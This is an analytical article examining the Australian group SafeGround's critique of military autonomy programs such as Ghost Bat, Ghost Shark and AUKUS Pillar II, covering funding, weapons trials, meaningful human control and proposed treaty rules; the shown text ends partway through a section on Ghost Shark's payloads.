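# SafeGround's critique of Australian military autonomy programs such as Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark

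## SafeGround and the programs it criticises

SafeGround is a small Australian non-profit that coordinates the national branch of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It argues that Australia is funding autonomous aircraft, submarines and military AI research without stating which decisions machines must never make or supporting a treaty that would set those limits. The Department of Defence and the Australian Defence Force (ADF), together called "Defence" here, reply that people stay in control of these machines and that existing law covers them.

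### The organisation

SafeGround's short primer *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) describes the group's purpose as reducing the impacts of "legacy and emerging weapons". Legacy weapons, chiefly landmines and unexploded cluster bombs, continue to maim people after the fighting stops. SafeGround worked on these before it took up autonomous weapons in January 2019, when it joined the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Byrne's *SafeGround joins Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2019) announced the membership and called for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons before any state deploys them. Matilda Byrne later led the Australian campaign as its national coordinator.

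The international coalition dates from 2012 and has more than 240 member organisations working in 70 countries. Besides SafeGround, its Australian members include Digital Rights Watch, the Independent and Peaceful Australia Network, the Medical Association for the Prevention of War, the Catholic peace group Pax Christi Australia, and Quakers in Canberra and Victoria.

SafeGround's work is modest in scale. Its *To Our Supporters and Those Who Have Just Found Us* (2022) lists as highlights a speech and a notice of motion by one member of parliament, Maria Vamvakinou; an interfaith session with 50 participants; some webinars; and two informal online briefings for small island states at the UN. The group was also preparing a killer-robot walking tour of Melbourne. The international campaign partly funded SafeGround's 2020 report on Australian programs, and SafeGround takes its treaty demands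 from a campaign guide for policy makers. These ties make the Australian argument hard to separate from the global one, though neither they nor the small scale of the work affects whether the critique is right.

### What the terms mean

Much of the dispute involves terms that people use loosely. An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no one aboard, controlled by a remote pilot, by software, or by both. The Australian parliamentary committee report *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* defines uncrewed systems more narrowly, as fully human-controlled, and autonomous systems as those that operate without human intervention, but it notes that witnesses often used the two terms interchangeably. Ghost Bat, the aircraft at the centre of the debate, fits neither definition. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, who heads the Air Force's capability branch, told the committee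 in November 2025 that he would call it "semi-autonomous" because a person is always in control of it.

The campaign is concerned with software that performs the *critical functions* of identifying, selecting and attacking a target, rather than software that only steers, navigates or senses.

In a recent trial of Ghost Bat, the uncrewed jet that Boeing builds for the Air Force, software flew the aircraft, but a person made the decision to attack. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026), the aircraft took off, flew itself and manoeuvred to a good release position at some distance from simulated threats. It dropped its bomb on a designated ground target only after a Boeing operator at a ground control station had authorised the attack.

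Suppose instead that the operator had sent the same aircraft to circle over an area for two hours and bomb any vehicle whose radar return matched a stored pattern. It would steer as before, and someone watching from the ground could not tell the two flights apart. But the software would now also choose which vehicle to bomb and when, without anyone having looked at that vehicle first. Ghost Bat would then be an *autonomous weapon*, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a person choosing each one.

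A weapon with a *human in the loop* waits for someone's approval before each attack, as in the bomb trial, while one with a *human on the loop* attacks unless a supervisor stops it.

The campaign's own standard is *meaningful human control*, by which it means enough human judgement over the target, place, time and duration of an attack for a person to be answerable for the result. A human in the loop does not guarantee this, because an operator who approves a new target every few seconds, with no time to check any of them, exercises very little judgement. The campaign uses "killer robot" to mean an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control, so the term is narrower than "autonomous weapon" and much narrower than "drone".

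The campaign ties its standard to *international humanitarian law*, the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. All three require judgement about a particular situation. In ordinary warfare a person is accountable for misjudging it, but the Parliament of Australia's committee noted that it is not always clear who would be accountable when autonomous systems are used.

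### The money

SafeGround began criticising these programs when they were mostly research, but they have since become purchases. In its 2024 plans, the government promised more than A$10 billion over a decade for uncrewed and autonomous systems. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), the ten-year spending plan of April 2026, raises that to between A$12 billion and A$15 billion, according to its factsheet. That includes up to A$8.1 billion for air, up to A$4.5 billion for sea and up to A$2.4 billion for land systems. The total is only about 3 per cent of the A$425 billion that the plan allots to military capability.

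The government has also not yet approved most of the planned spending. The Australian Department of Defence's full plan lists A$6.1 billion to A$8.1 billion for uncrewed aircraft, of which the government has approved A$1.1 billion. The plan also lists A$4.8 billion to A$5.8 billion for undersea warfare and uncrewed maritime systems, with A$1.8 billion approved.

Defence's totals do not quite agree. The undersea range starts above the factsheet's ceiling for the whole maritime domain, probably because that budget line also covers things other than uncrewed vehicles. A text box on Ghost Bat in the same plan puts uncrewed aircraft at about A$4.3 billion, the bottom of the 2024 range, but the budget table a page later gives the higher figure. A single number for Australia's "killer drone" budget is therefore ambiguous unless its source is given. The contract values for particular machines are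 clearer.

### Trusted Autonomous Systems

The Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (TAS), the oldest of the programs, began in 2017 with A$50 million for its first seven years. Its job was to bring Defence, arms companies and universities together for research on autonomy, and it built no weapon of its own. SafeGround credits TAS with the rapid growth of such collaboration since then, and therefore includes it in the critique alongside an aircraft and a submarine.

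Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* reports that TAS has since disbanded, but gives no date or reason. The first seven years of TAS's funding would have run out in 2024, which may be the whole explanation. The article also quotes TAS's former chief executive, Glen Schafer, who now runs a company that develops control software for groups of robots.

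The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), a Defence body that pays companies and universities to turn new technology into equipment quickly, has between A$3.8 billion and A$4.3 billion to spend over the decade. That may be around A$400 million a year, compared with the A$7 million or so that TAS had, though not all of ASCA's money is for autonomy. ASCA awarded the Australian company Innovaero an A$20.8 million contract for a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before it strikes. SafeGround's primer opens with loitering munitions in Ukraine as its example of growing autonomy in weapons.

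### Ghost Bat

The MQ-28A Ghost Bat, formerly called Loyal Wingman, is a "collaborative combat aircraft", an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed ones and takes on some of their more dangerous or tedious work. Boeing Defence Australia is developing it with the Air Force, and it is the first military aircraft designed and built in Australia in more than 50 years. Defence wants it for sensing, electronic warfare, strike and missile defence. A person can control it from a ground station or another aircraft. According to Hogan, it had flown about 170 hours in more than 100 flights by November 2025.

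The government had put A$1 billion into developing Ghost Bat by June 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). Six months later it added about A$1.4 billion. This pays for six operational Block 2 aircraft and the development of an improved Block 3 prototype, according to the department's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). The defence publisher Janes lists earlier orders for ten Block 1 aircraft and then three Block 2 aircraft. Powell puts the total funding at more than A$2 billion, which is consistent with the sum of the two government figures.

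According to the same release, the program supports more than 440 jobs and over 200 Australian suppliers, and 70 per cent of its spending goes to Australian industry. Ministers present Ghost Bat as industrial policy as much as defence policy, so a campaign to put limits on it also has to address people outside the military.

As of late 2026, Ghost Bat is an armed aircraft that is in production but still being tested. It has shot down a target drone with a missile and dropped its first bomb, in a trial reported on 1 December. In 2026 it also took part in the multinational exercise Valiant Shield and made test flights from a US Navy base at Point Mugu. In February, Arthur (2026) reported in *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* that the Air Force was on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028.

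### Ghost Shark

Ghost Shark is a robot submarine, which Defence calls an "extra-large autonomous undersea vehicle". It is small enough to travel in a shipping container and can cover long distances without a crew. The Navy wants it for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance, strike and logistics. The Australian arm of Anduril, an American defence technology company, developed it with Defence's scientists and builds it.

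Ghost Shark began with a 2022 contract for three prototypes in three years. According to Anduril's press release, carried in Naval News' *Anduril’s Ghost Shark XLAUV Debuts in Australia*, the co-development contract was worth A$140 million. According to a later government account, carried by the industry network AIDN, the government alone had invested about A$140 million by September 2025, including in payloads and production facilities. The two figures may not refer to the same money, since the Australian Department of Defence's *First Autonomous Undersea Vehicle ‘Ghost Shark’ Prototype Ready* (2024) describes Ghost Shark as jointly funded.

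That first prototype was ready in April 2024, a year ahead of schedule, and the government made the program ASCA's "Mission Zero". At the opening of Anduril's Sydney factory in October 2025, Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, said that all three prototypes had arrived on budget (Conroy 2025, *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening*).

By then the government had decided to buy a fleet of Ghost Sharks. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced the purchase on 10 September 2025 at A$1.7 billion, which covers delivery, maintenance and further development over five years. The 2026 investment plan and the government's statement of October 2026 give the same figure. An AFP report in eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026) gives A$1.8 billion, but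 the government's figure is the better one to use. In the investment plan's entry on Ghost Shark, Defence gives the price but not the number of vehicles, although it does give a number, 55, for the Bluebottle, a surveillance vessel that runs on solar, wind and wave power on the surface.

SafeGround's 2025 primer describes Ghost Shark as a contract with Anduril from the military's Next Generation Technology Fund. This description fits the prototype stage but understates what came after. In October 2026, Conroy said that Ghost Sharks were coming off the production line "at an increasing rate" and going to the Navy, and the government disclosed payloads for them, including sea mines and aerial drones. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026) reprints the statement in full.

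### AUKUS Pillar II

AUKUS is the 2021 security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II is for sharing advanced technology, including artificial intelligence and autonomy. Pillar II is a framework for joint projects and has no separate line in Defence's chart of spending by priority, so it is harder to cost than Ghost Bat or Ghost Shark.

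Some of its results are already in use. The partners use shared algorithms to help human operators sort through data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. According to the Australian Department of Defence, in 2025 they put AI models into autonomous and robotic systems that carried out surveillance and simulated strikes on a range of targets, "all with a human in the loop". The partners also test maritime equipment together in the Maritime Big Play exercises, now in their fourth year. The latest, Maritime Big Play Pacific, ran near San Diego from 5 to 25 October 2026, and Australia planned to bring some of its new undersea payloads.

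On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers chose payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles as the first "signature project" of Pillar II. A payload is the equipment that performs a vehicle's main task. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako describes these payloads as AI-enabled and expects the first deliveries from 2027. He sees the project as a move from experiments towards operational use. The Australian government's October statement refers more vaguely to "cutting-edge payloads and enabling systems". Neither text specifies whether the AI will navigate, interpret sonar or help to select targets, and only helping to select targets would involve the critical functions.

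## What SafeGround objects to and what it asks for

SafeGround has made much the same argument since 2020, in a long report, several articles, a primer and a podcast. It runs in four steps:

1. A machine should never decide whom to kill.
2. Australia is paying for the parts of machines that could.
3. Australia has no policy that reserves such decisions for people.
4. The government should therefore adopt one, and back a treaty that would bind other countries as well.

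### Why a machine should not decide

Caldwell's *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020) gives the longest defence of the first step. One of its arguments is that letting software decide that a person will die violates human dignity, even if the software makes the same choice a careful soldier would have made. Better software cannot answer that objection, though argument is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't already find it compelling.

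The rest of the case does depend on how well machines perform. Suppose a child in a war zone picks up a gun from the ground. A machine instructed to treat anyone carrying a gun as a combatant would fire, whereas a soldier would probably understand what had happened and hold back. Caldwell thought that nobody could program this understanding into a weapon. That claim was more plausible in 2020 than it is now, when ordinary AI models can recognise a child holding a rifle in a picture. Doing so reliably from a moving aircraft, against an enemy trying to fool the sensors, is much harder. But it is an engineering problem, so this part of the case may no longer hold if machines improve.

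SafeGround also worries that governments that can fight without risking their own soldiers may start more wars, and that machines reacting to each other at machine speed leave no time for people to reconsider. Rodsted (2020), in *Matilda Byrne on Australia and Killer Robots*, gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false warning of an American nuclear attack in the early 1980s.

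In 2021, Defence told the MP Josh Wilson that autonomous weapons might save lives by reducing casualties. McNabb (2021) rejects this answer in *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* because of the risk of escalation. Both could be right, since each attack might kill fewer bystanders while the number of attacks goes up. McNabb gives no figures to show which effect is larger.

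### The missing policy

Australia's spending on autonomy is easy to document, but there is little evidence that the country intends to build killer robots. When Rodsted asked whether Australian universities were working on them, Byrne answered "probably", because the research would be easy to redirect and Defence had not disclosed enough for anyone to know. Byrne makes the point about redirection better in a later SafeGround podcast, *Unpacking Australia's Arms Industry* (2025). Much of the hardware and software in a weapon has other uses, so the people who make one part often cannot tell where it will end up. Byrne had earlier described developers who might have to turn down work on machines that target agricultural pests, for fear that someone will repurpose the machines.

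The charge that no policy sets a limit has better support. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons*, Byrne wrote in 2023 that the government would not confirm human control over the critical functions when asked directly. Defence replied only that the chain of command remains accountable. That reply doesn't establish human control, because a commander can be accountable for a weapon that chose its own target.

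Byrne made a related complaint about the "System of Control", Defence's name for the layers of law, policy, training, testing and command that govern its weapons. According to Declassified Australia's *Killing by Algorithm* (2023), the system had no specific provisions on autonomy. *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* (Byrne, 2026) repeats the complaint and adds that Defence had never formally adopted the ethics checklist from research it had commissioned.

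The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) appeared a month after that article and partly addresses it. Every AI system must now have an "Accountable Officer", an identifiable official who answers for what the system does and makes sure it has an appropriate "control model", which describes how people and the machine interact. The examples range from direct human oversight to "Machine-Machine-Teaming", and Defence neither ranks them nor excludes any of them from weapons. Staff must also seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when they put AI into a weapon. The policy puts human judgement at its centre, but it names no weapon that Defence will refuse to build and no decision that must stay with a person. SafeGround had been complaining about the lack of such limits.

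Outside the campaign, The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) also finds that governance has not kept up with spending, though it describes AI as necessary to Australia's defence strategy. It proposes, among other measures, thresholds that would slow AI-assisted decisions at points where a conflict might escalate.

### What SafeGround does not claim

SafeGround does not oppose military AI as such. Caldwell welcomes a Trusted Autonomous Systems project on software that would advise operators, in nearly real time, about legal and ethical issues in fire missions. In the report, SafeGround does not ask technology companies to stop working with Defence, only to take responsibility for what becomes of their work. In the 2025 podcast, SafeGround's coordinator accepts that the armed ground vehicles of smaller Australian firms have a human operator for targeting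 "at this stage".

SafeGround's main objection is to the lack of a commitment, so Defence cannot fully answer it by describing current practice. The objection would hold even if a person approved every shot that Australian machines fire today.

SafeGround's wording sometimes goes further than this. Caldwell calls the three Loyal Wingman prototypes "fully autonomous aircraft". That might just mean aircraft that fly themselves, but the same report uses "fully autonomous weapons" to mean killer robots, so a reader who has learned that usage will naturally think Boeing was building one. In the conclusion, Caldwell writes that Defence is developing or researching "explicitly fully autonomous weapons in some cases", but the closest project the report describes is research on ethics.

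The phrase "unregulated AI warfare" in the 2026 article is also imprecise, because the law of armed conflict and Defence's weapons reviews do regulate these machines, however inadequately. Such wording makes it easier for a defender of Ghost Bat to dismiss the critique by showing that the aircraft isn't a killer robot, without addressing what limits should apply.

### Loyal Wingman and the ethics project

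When Caldwell wrote, the government had committed A$40 million to Loyal Wingman, and Defence's long-term plan included options to invest in "autonomous combat aircraft". Caldwell objected that the project was going ahead with no guarantee that people would keep meaningful control over lethal force.

The aircraft, now called Ghost Bat, has since acquired weapons, which makes the objection more pressing. The Boeing operator's approval in the bomb trial is good evidence of how Boeing ran that trial, but unlike a guarantee, it doesn't bind the Air Force in a war ten years from now.

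SafeGround has made surprisingly little use of this point. Powell dates Ghost Bat's missile shot to late 2025, but Byrne's February 2026 article does not mention it. The article's discussion of the aircraft is mostly about Boeing's new factory near Toowoomba and whether "Canberra or Washington" benefits from it.

The ethics project drew stronger criticism. Trusted Autonomous Systems, the University of Queensland and the University of New South Wales in Canberra shared A$9 million to work on the law and ethics of autonomous systems. Caldwell calls the project a "misguided" attempt to program ethics into autonomous weapons, and Byrne called the idea "very bizarre" on Rodsted's podcast. Caldwell argues that even if the attempt succeeded, a machine would still be deciding who dies. Caldwell also suspects that the research helps the government keep its options open, since it can call a ban premature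 while the work continues.

The suspicion about motive is plausible, but the objection to the research itself seems overstated. One of the project pages Caldwell cites is titled "Defining the ethics and law of autonomous systems", a wider subject than programming ethics into weapons and one that a campaign for legal limits might well want studied. Software that recognises a hospital could also warn a pilot away from it, a kind of help Caldwell approves of elsewhere. The objection does hold against using such software in place of human judgement. Even Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist who doubts the value of a human in the loop, agrees with SafeGround on that narrower point. He told Powell that talk of "ethical" autonomous weapons is misguided because the commander or operator decides what is ethical.

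### Ghost Shark, Anduril and AUKUS

SafeGround objects to Ghost Shark largely because of its maker, Anduril. Byrne points out that the company is closely tied to the American military and cited AUKUS when it expanded into Australia. The 2026 article also accuses Anduril of complicity in war crimes in Sudan through its partnership with a weapons maker in the United Arab Emirates, though it mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. Fair or not, the accusation concerns the company's business abroad and would apply equally if the submarine had a crew.

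In its 2025 primer, SafeGround objects that Australia has gone ahead with Ghost Shark and Ghost Bat without setting limits on autonomy. In Declassified Australia's *Australia Pushes Ahead in the AI Arms Race* (2024), Byrne also warns that autonomous weapons may malfunction and cause environmental damage at sea, where no one is watching closely. Byrne connects this to the concerns of Pacific island states.

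SafeGround sees AUKUS as a political reason for the missing policy. Soon after the pact was announced, McNabb argued that it ties Australian defence to the goals of two countries that are developing autonomous weapons. Byrne argues that it limits Australia's independence and increases its reliance on Washington. Joint exercises give these arguments some support. At the 2024 exercise in Australia, the partners tested Ghost Shark and the OWL-B, a long-range strike glider that can loiter.

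AUKUS cannot have caused the government to call a ban premature, because it was already doing so in 2017, four years before the pact existed. The pact may make that position harder to change, but Australia has departed from US policy before despite the alliance. As Byrne noted in Declassified Australia, it signed the 1997 treaty against landmines, which the United States did not sign.

The British example counts against the explanation too. According to an article on The Cove, the Army's professional education site, British military doctrine uses the phrase "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement suited to the context. Australia could therefore adopt the campaign's phrase without diverging from its allies. The same article describes Australia's position in the UN talks as AUKUS-aligned, so the pressure may be real, but it does not explain why Australia has no standard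 of its own.

Byrne's better argument for rules is that the three AUKUS partners may interpret the law of armed conflict differently while building and using weapons together. A treaty would give them one set of requirements, which should appeal even to supporters of AUKUS.

### The slippery slope

SafeGround's most specific warning is about small companies. Cyborg Dynamics and Skyborne Technologies, both from Queensland, set up a joint venture called Athena AI to make software that tracks, identifies and selects targets. Cyborg Dynamics also helped develop the Warfighter, an armed ground vehicle, and Skyborne helped develop a backpack drone that fires grenades. In 2023 Byrne called the software "a dangerous step towards fully autonomous weapons" in Declassified Australia. In the 2025 podcast Byrne asked listeners to imagine a future in which companies combined the software with the armed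 vehicles.

By February 2026 this had partly happened. An American company had bought Athena AI and now operates as Sightline Intelligence. Byrne reports that publicity for the Warfighter describes the software as integrated into it.

If the software marks a possible target on a screen and an operator decides whether to fire, though, the Warfighter is still a remote-controlled weapon with software that helps find targets. It would become an autonomous weapon if someone let the software's choice trigger the gun directly. The campaign would also treat it as one if the operator approved targets too quickly to check them. A military would also have to buy the vehicle and use it that way. Either Australian Defence lawyers would have to approve it, or it would have to go to a foreign customer with looser rules.

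Some of this could happen quickly, because once software can pick out a target and a gun can fire by remote control, connecting the two may not take much engineering. Byrne's 2024 article in Declassified Australia describes a Ukrainian example, the Saker Scout drone, which its maker says can identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object autonomously. Armies also have a motive to connect them, because machines react faster than people. Exports are the part of this process that Australia controls least. The American drone maker Red Cat already uses Athena AI's software, and when parliamentarians asked about exports in April 2023, the minister's office answered that there was no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

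So the warning is reasonable as a claim about what is now technically easy. It is much weaker as a prediction of what Defence will do, since none of SafeGround's texts shows Defence asking for a weapon that chooses its own targets. The case is also awkward for SafeGround, because in 2020 Caldwell welcomed software that advises operators on targets, and named Cyborg Dynamics and Skyborne among the companies leading projects of this kind. The same software may be a decision aid or part of a killer robot, depending on what it is connected to. This is a reason to regulate the connection rather than the software, and the rule on human control that SafeGround demands would do that.

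### The argument from Defence's promise

SafeGround's neatest argument uses Defence's own words. In October 2019 Peter Tesch, a deputy secretary of the department, told a Senate committee that all ADF weapons "are and will be compliant with our legal obligations". Caldwell replies that fully autonomous weapons would break the law, and that Australia could therefore never deploy one if Tesch was right. The failure to rule them out then "appears contradictory". Set out in full, the argument is:

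- Defence will only ever use lawful weapons.
- No fully autonomous weapon can be lawful.
- Therefore Defence will never use a fully autonomous weapon, and loses nothing by ruling them out.

The argument is valid, and Defence accepts the first premise. It told the inquiry behind the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* that it will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully. But the conclusion depends on the claim that all fully autonomous weapons are unlawful. Defence has never accepted that claim, so it isn't contradicting itself.

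Caldwell supports it with several arguments of uneven strength. The strongest is about proportionality. The Australian military manual requires a commander to "weigh" the two sides, which Caldwell regards as an inherently human judgement about a particular moment in a particular campaign. The Australian Human Rights Commission took a similar view at the inquiry, where it said that AI arguably cannot apply the proportionality rule, however much the technology improves, because it cannot understand the value of human life.

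The weakest argument relies on the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in situations that treaties do not cover. Caldwell's evidence of public conscience is an open letter from AI experts rather than from the general public.

Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the same inquiry that existing rules can in principle deal with new technologies, though many of those rules may need new interpretation. If so, whether a weapon is lawful will depend on where and how people use it. A weapon that attacks only warships, in an empty stretch of sea, for one hour, raises few of the difficulties of one that searches for fighters in a city. SafeGround might answer that the first weapon is under meaningful human control, because a person has limited the target, place and time. It would then not be "fully autonomous"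 in SafeGround's sense, and SafeGround's claim would still stand. But the claim would cover fewer weapons, and the dispute would then be about how much control is enough.

Defence also has a simpler reply, which is that an *Article 36 review*, the legal check of new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires, covers one weapon at a time. Defence can promise to reject every weapon that fails the check without accepting that a whole category will fail, just as a medicines regulator can promise to approve only safe drugs without banning a class of drugs in advance.

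SafeGround faces a further difficulty, because if existing law already forbids all fully autonomous weapons, the government has a point when it says that existing law is enough. Caldwell answers that a treaty would "bolster and clarify" the law. That seems right. With landmines and cluster bombs, governments could have judged each model separately but agreed to prohibit the whole category. SafeGround can therefore argue that fully autonomous weapons ought to be unlawful without claiming that they already are. All that remains of the argument from Defence's promise is a fair challenge to describe one weapon without meaningful human control that Defence would want and could lawfully use.

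### The demands

SafeGround wants the Australian government to adopt a domestic policy that explicitly rules out fully autonomous weapons, limits autonomy in other weapons and guarantees meaningful human control. It also wants companies and universities to adopt their own rules. The texts give little detail about what a domestic policy would contain. "Meaningful human control" could mean that a person must approve each target, or it could mean that a person must set the area, duration and type of target, which would be a much less strict rule.

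The demand for a treaty is more precise, and it has changed. In 2020 Caldwell called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. By late 2021 McNabb was asking for a mixture of prohibitions and regulation, and SafeGround's primer sets this out in three elements:

- **A general obligation** to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, for any weapon that uses sensors to detect and engage targets.
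- **Two prohibitions.** One covers autonomous weapons that target people. The other covers those that nobody can use with meaningful human control, such as weapons whose area and time of operation have no limit, or whose operators cannot predict or understand what will trigger an attack.
- **Positive obligations** for all remaining autonomous weapons, covering how people make decisions, how engineers design the weapon and how forces operate it.

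Such a treaty would allow some autonomous weapons. A Ghost Shark might be legal if it attacked only warships, within a fixed area and for a fixed time, and its crew ashore understood what would trigger an attack. A Ghost Bat that searched for individual soldiers would be illegal however accurate it was. The primer does not specify whether attacking a truck counts as targeting its driver, so it is less clear how the treaty would treat vehicles with people inside them.

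These demands are close to what diplomats have been drafting. On 4 September 2026 the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons adopted, by consensus, a report on its three years of work. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Three days earlier, Bonnie Docherty had welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations in a statement that appears in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the text. SafeGround regards it as essential that the instrument be legally binding, but the consensus left that undecided.

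## Who controls the use of force in Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark

### The military case for the machines

The argument for Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark starts with Australia's small defence force and the large area of ocean it has to watch. In September 2025 a journalist asked Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, then chief of the Navy, how a service short of people would handle a new fleet. Hammond replied that Ghost Shark helps because it needs maintenance but no crew, according to the transcript in Defence Ministers' *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025).

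Uncrewed machines also keep people out of danger. In Defence Ministers' *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025), David Goodrich, who runs Anduril's Australian arm, says the submarine can do "the dull, the dirty and the dangerous" work. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* quotes Conroy describing Ghost Bat as "a vital layer of protection for our aviators".

Goodrich told the Australian parliamentary committee that not even the United States can afford to keep firing $5 million missiles at $50,000 drones. But Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark are also expensive, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, told the committee that such high-end systems deserve funding but are "not a complete solution". The committee accepted the general case for uncrewed and autonomous systems, calling them "a fact of modern warfare", and asked the government to give more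 attention to small, expendable ones.

Oleksandra Molloy, an aviation lecturer at the University of New South Wales, told the committee that three countries had armed drones in 2010 and 118 had them in 2024. When the government announced the Ghost Shark purchase, journalists pointed out that China had paraded giant autonomous submarines the week before. Byrne names China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States as countries pushing ahead, but treats the race as a reason for limits.

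SafeGround could accept most of the military case without giving up its demand, because nearly all of that case supports taking people out of the vehicle rather than letting the vehicle choose whom to attack. A pilot who stays on the ground is just as safe whether software or a colleague picks the target, and Molloy's account of the advantages of armed drones describes people flying them remotely.

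Two parts of the case do apply to the critical functions. The first is speed. Tanya Monro, the chief defence scientist, says that AI is most useful where people must decide quickly and have too much information to process. The second is the need for silence. Hammond described Ghost Shark as able to operate "unseen, undetected underwater over extended periods", which it can't do if it has to keep requesting permission.

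### What officials have said about control

Australian officials have addressed human control several times since 2017, rarely in the same words. Julie Bishop, then foreign minister, spoke of "human interaction" that year. In 2019 General Angus Campbell, then chief of the Defence Force, said there was no single answer to where the human sits.

Campbell's view is reasonable. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners may have days to study a building, and one rule for both would be clumsy. But if control over the use of force differs from weapon to weapon, Defence needs to explain who has it for each one.

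For Ghost Bat, Air Vice-Marshal Hogan came close to giving one in November 2025 by saying that a person always controls the aircraft. But Hogan was describing practice rather than setting a rule, and the evidence was mostly about movement. Hogan said the aircraft had shown that it could "move autonomously under control" and would relieve people of jobs like "looking over the fence". These remarks came less than three weeks before Ghost Bat first fired a missile.

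Ministers have described the systems differently when announcing purchases. Conroy said in September 2025 that Ghost Shark was about adding "a lethal, autonomous capability" to the Navy. That is compatible with human control if the submarine steers itself and people decide what it attacks, but Conroy didn't say it would work that way.

Later that month Penny Wong, the foreign minister, warned the UN Security Council about AI in nuclear weapons and uncrewed systems, arguing that AI has no conscience and cannot be held accountable for what it does. In a 2026 article, Byrne welcomes Wong's remarks as close to what a growing number of countries and UN officials believe. They are also close to SafeGround's view, which makes it odder that Defence has no matching rule.

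In August 2026, a journalist asked Hammond, by then chief of the Defence Force, whether Australia would inevitably follow if its enemies took humans out of the loop (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Hammond talked about strategic patience and the value of allies but did not answer yes or no. Hammond also said that AI lets Ghost Shark "behave much like a crewed submarine" and put the safety of mariners first. That sounds like collision avoidance, which is useful but is not one of the critical functions. At the same event, Monro called AI "a tool in the hands of the expert and the war fighter".

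SafeGround replies that neither interaction nor a chain of command amounts to control. A soldier who buries a landmine has interacted with it, but doesn't control whom it harms. This reply works against Bishop's phrase but is less fair to Hogan, who made a more specific claim that can be compared with what happened at Woomera a few weeks later.

### The missile shot over Woomera

On 8 December 2025 a Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. Three aircraft took part, and Boeing (2025) describes the sequence:

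1. The Ghost Bat, an E-7A Wedgetail (a crewed radar plane) and an F/A-18F Super Hornet (a crewed fighter) took off from separate places.
2. An operator aboard the Wedgetail took charge of the Ghost Bat in flight.
3. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data.
4. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, received authorisation from the Wedgetail and fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile.

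A crewed fighter found the target, someone in another aircraft approved the shot, and software flew the Ghost Bat in between. The Ghost Bat was therefore not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, although Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement". The account from the Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes how technicians loaded the missile but leaves out the authorisation, so the best public evidence for Defence's claim of human control comes from Boeing, the manufacturer.

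The bomb trial reported in December 2026 followed the same pattern, except that a Boeing employee approved the release. In *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) add that company video shows technicians loading an inert bomb, and that Boeing has not disclosed the type of target.

Both trials support Hogan, but they involved decisions about as easy as such decisions get. At Woomera, the target was a Defence-supplied drone over a test range, and the operator had no reason to doubt what it was. Neither account gives the time the operator had to decide or the information on the screen, and the campaign's standard depends on both.

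Defence might give each operator several machines to control. In another trial, in June 2025, one person aboard a Wedgetail controlled two Ghost Bats in flight and a third, simulated one on a mission against an airborne target, according to an earlier release from Boeing (2025). One person may be able to manage three aircraft, but Hammond expects "swarms" to work with crewed vessels in the future. As the number of machines per person grows, approval eventually becomes a formality.

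### What Ghost Shark will carry

There is no comparable public account of a Ghost Shark using a weapon, but the government revealed previously secret payloads at Anduril's Sydney factory on 19 October 2026. One Ghost Shark can release 12 sea mines at a time, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Details Ghost Shark's 12-Mine Capacity Ahead of AUKUS Exercise* (2026). It can also leave supplies underwater for later use, which Newdick's *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time* (2026) describes as seabed resupply.

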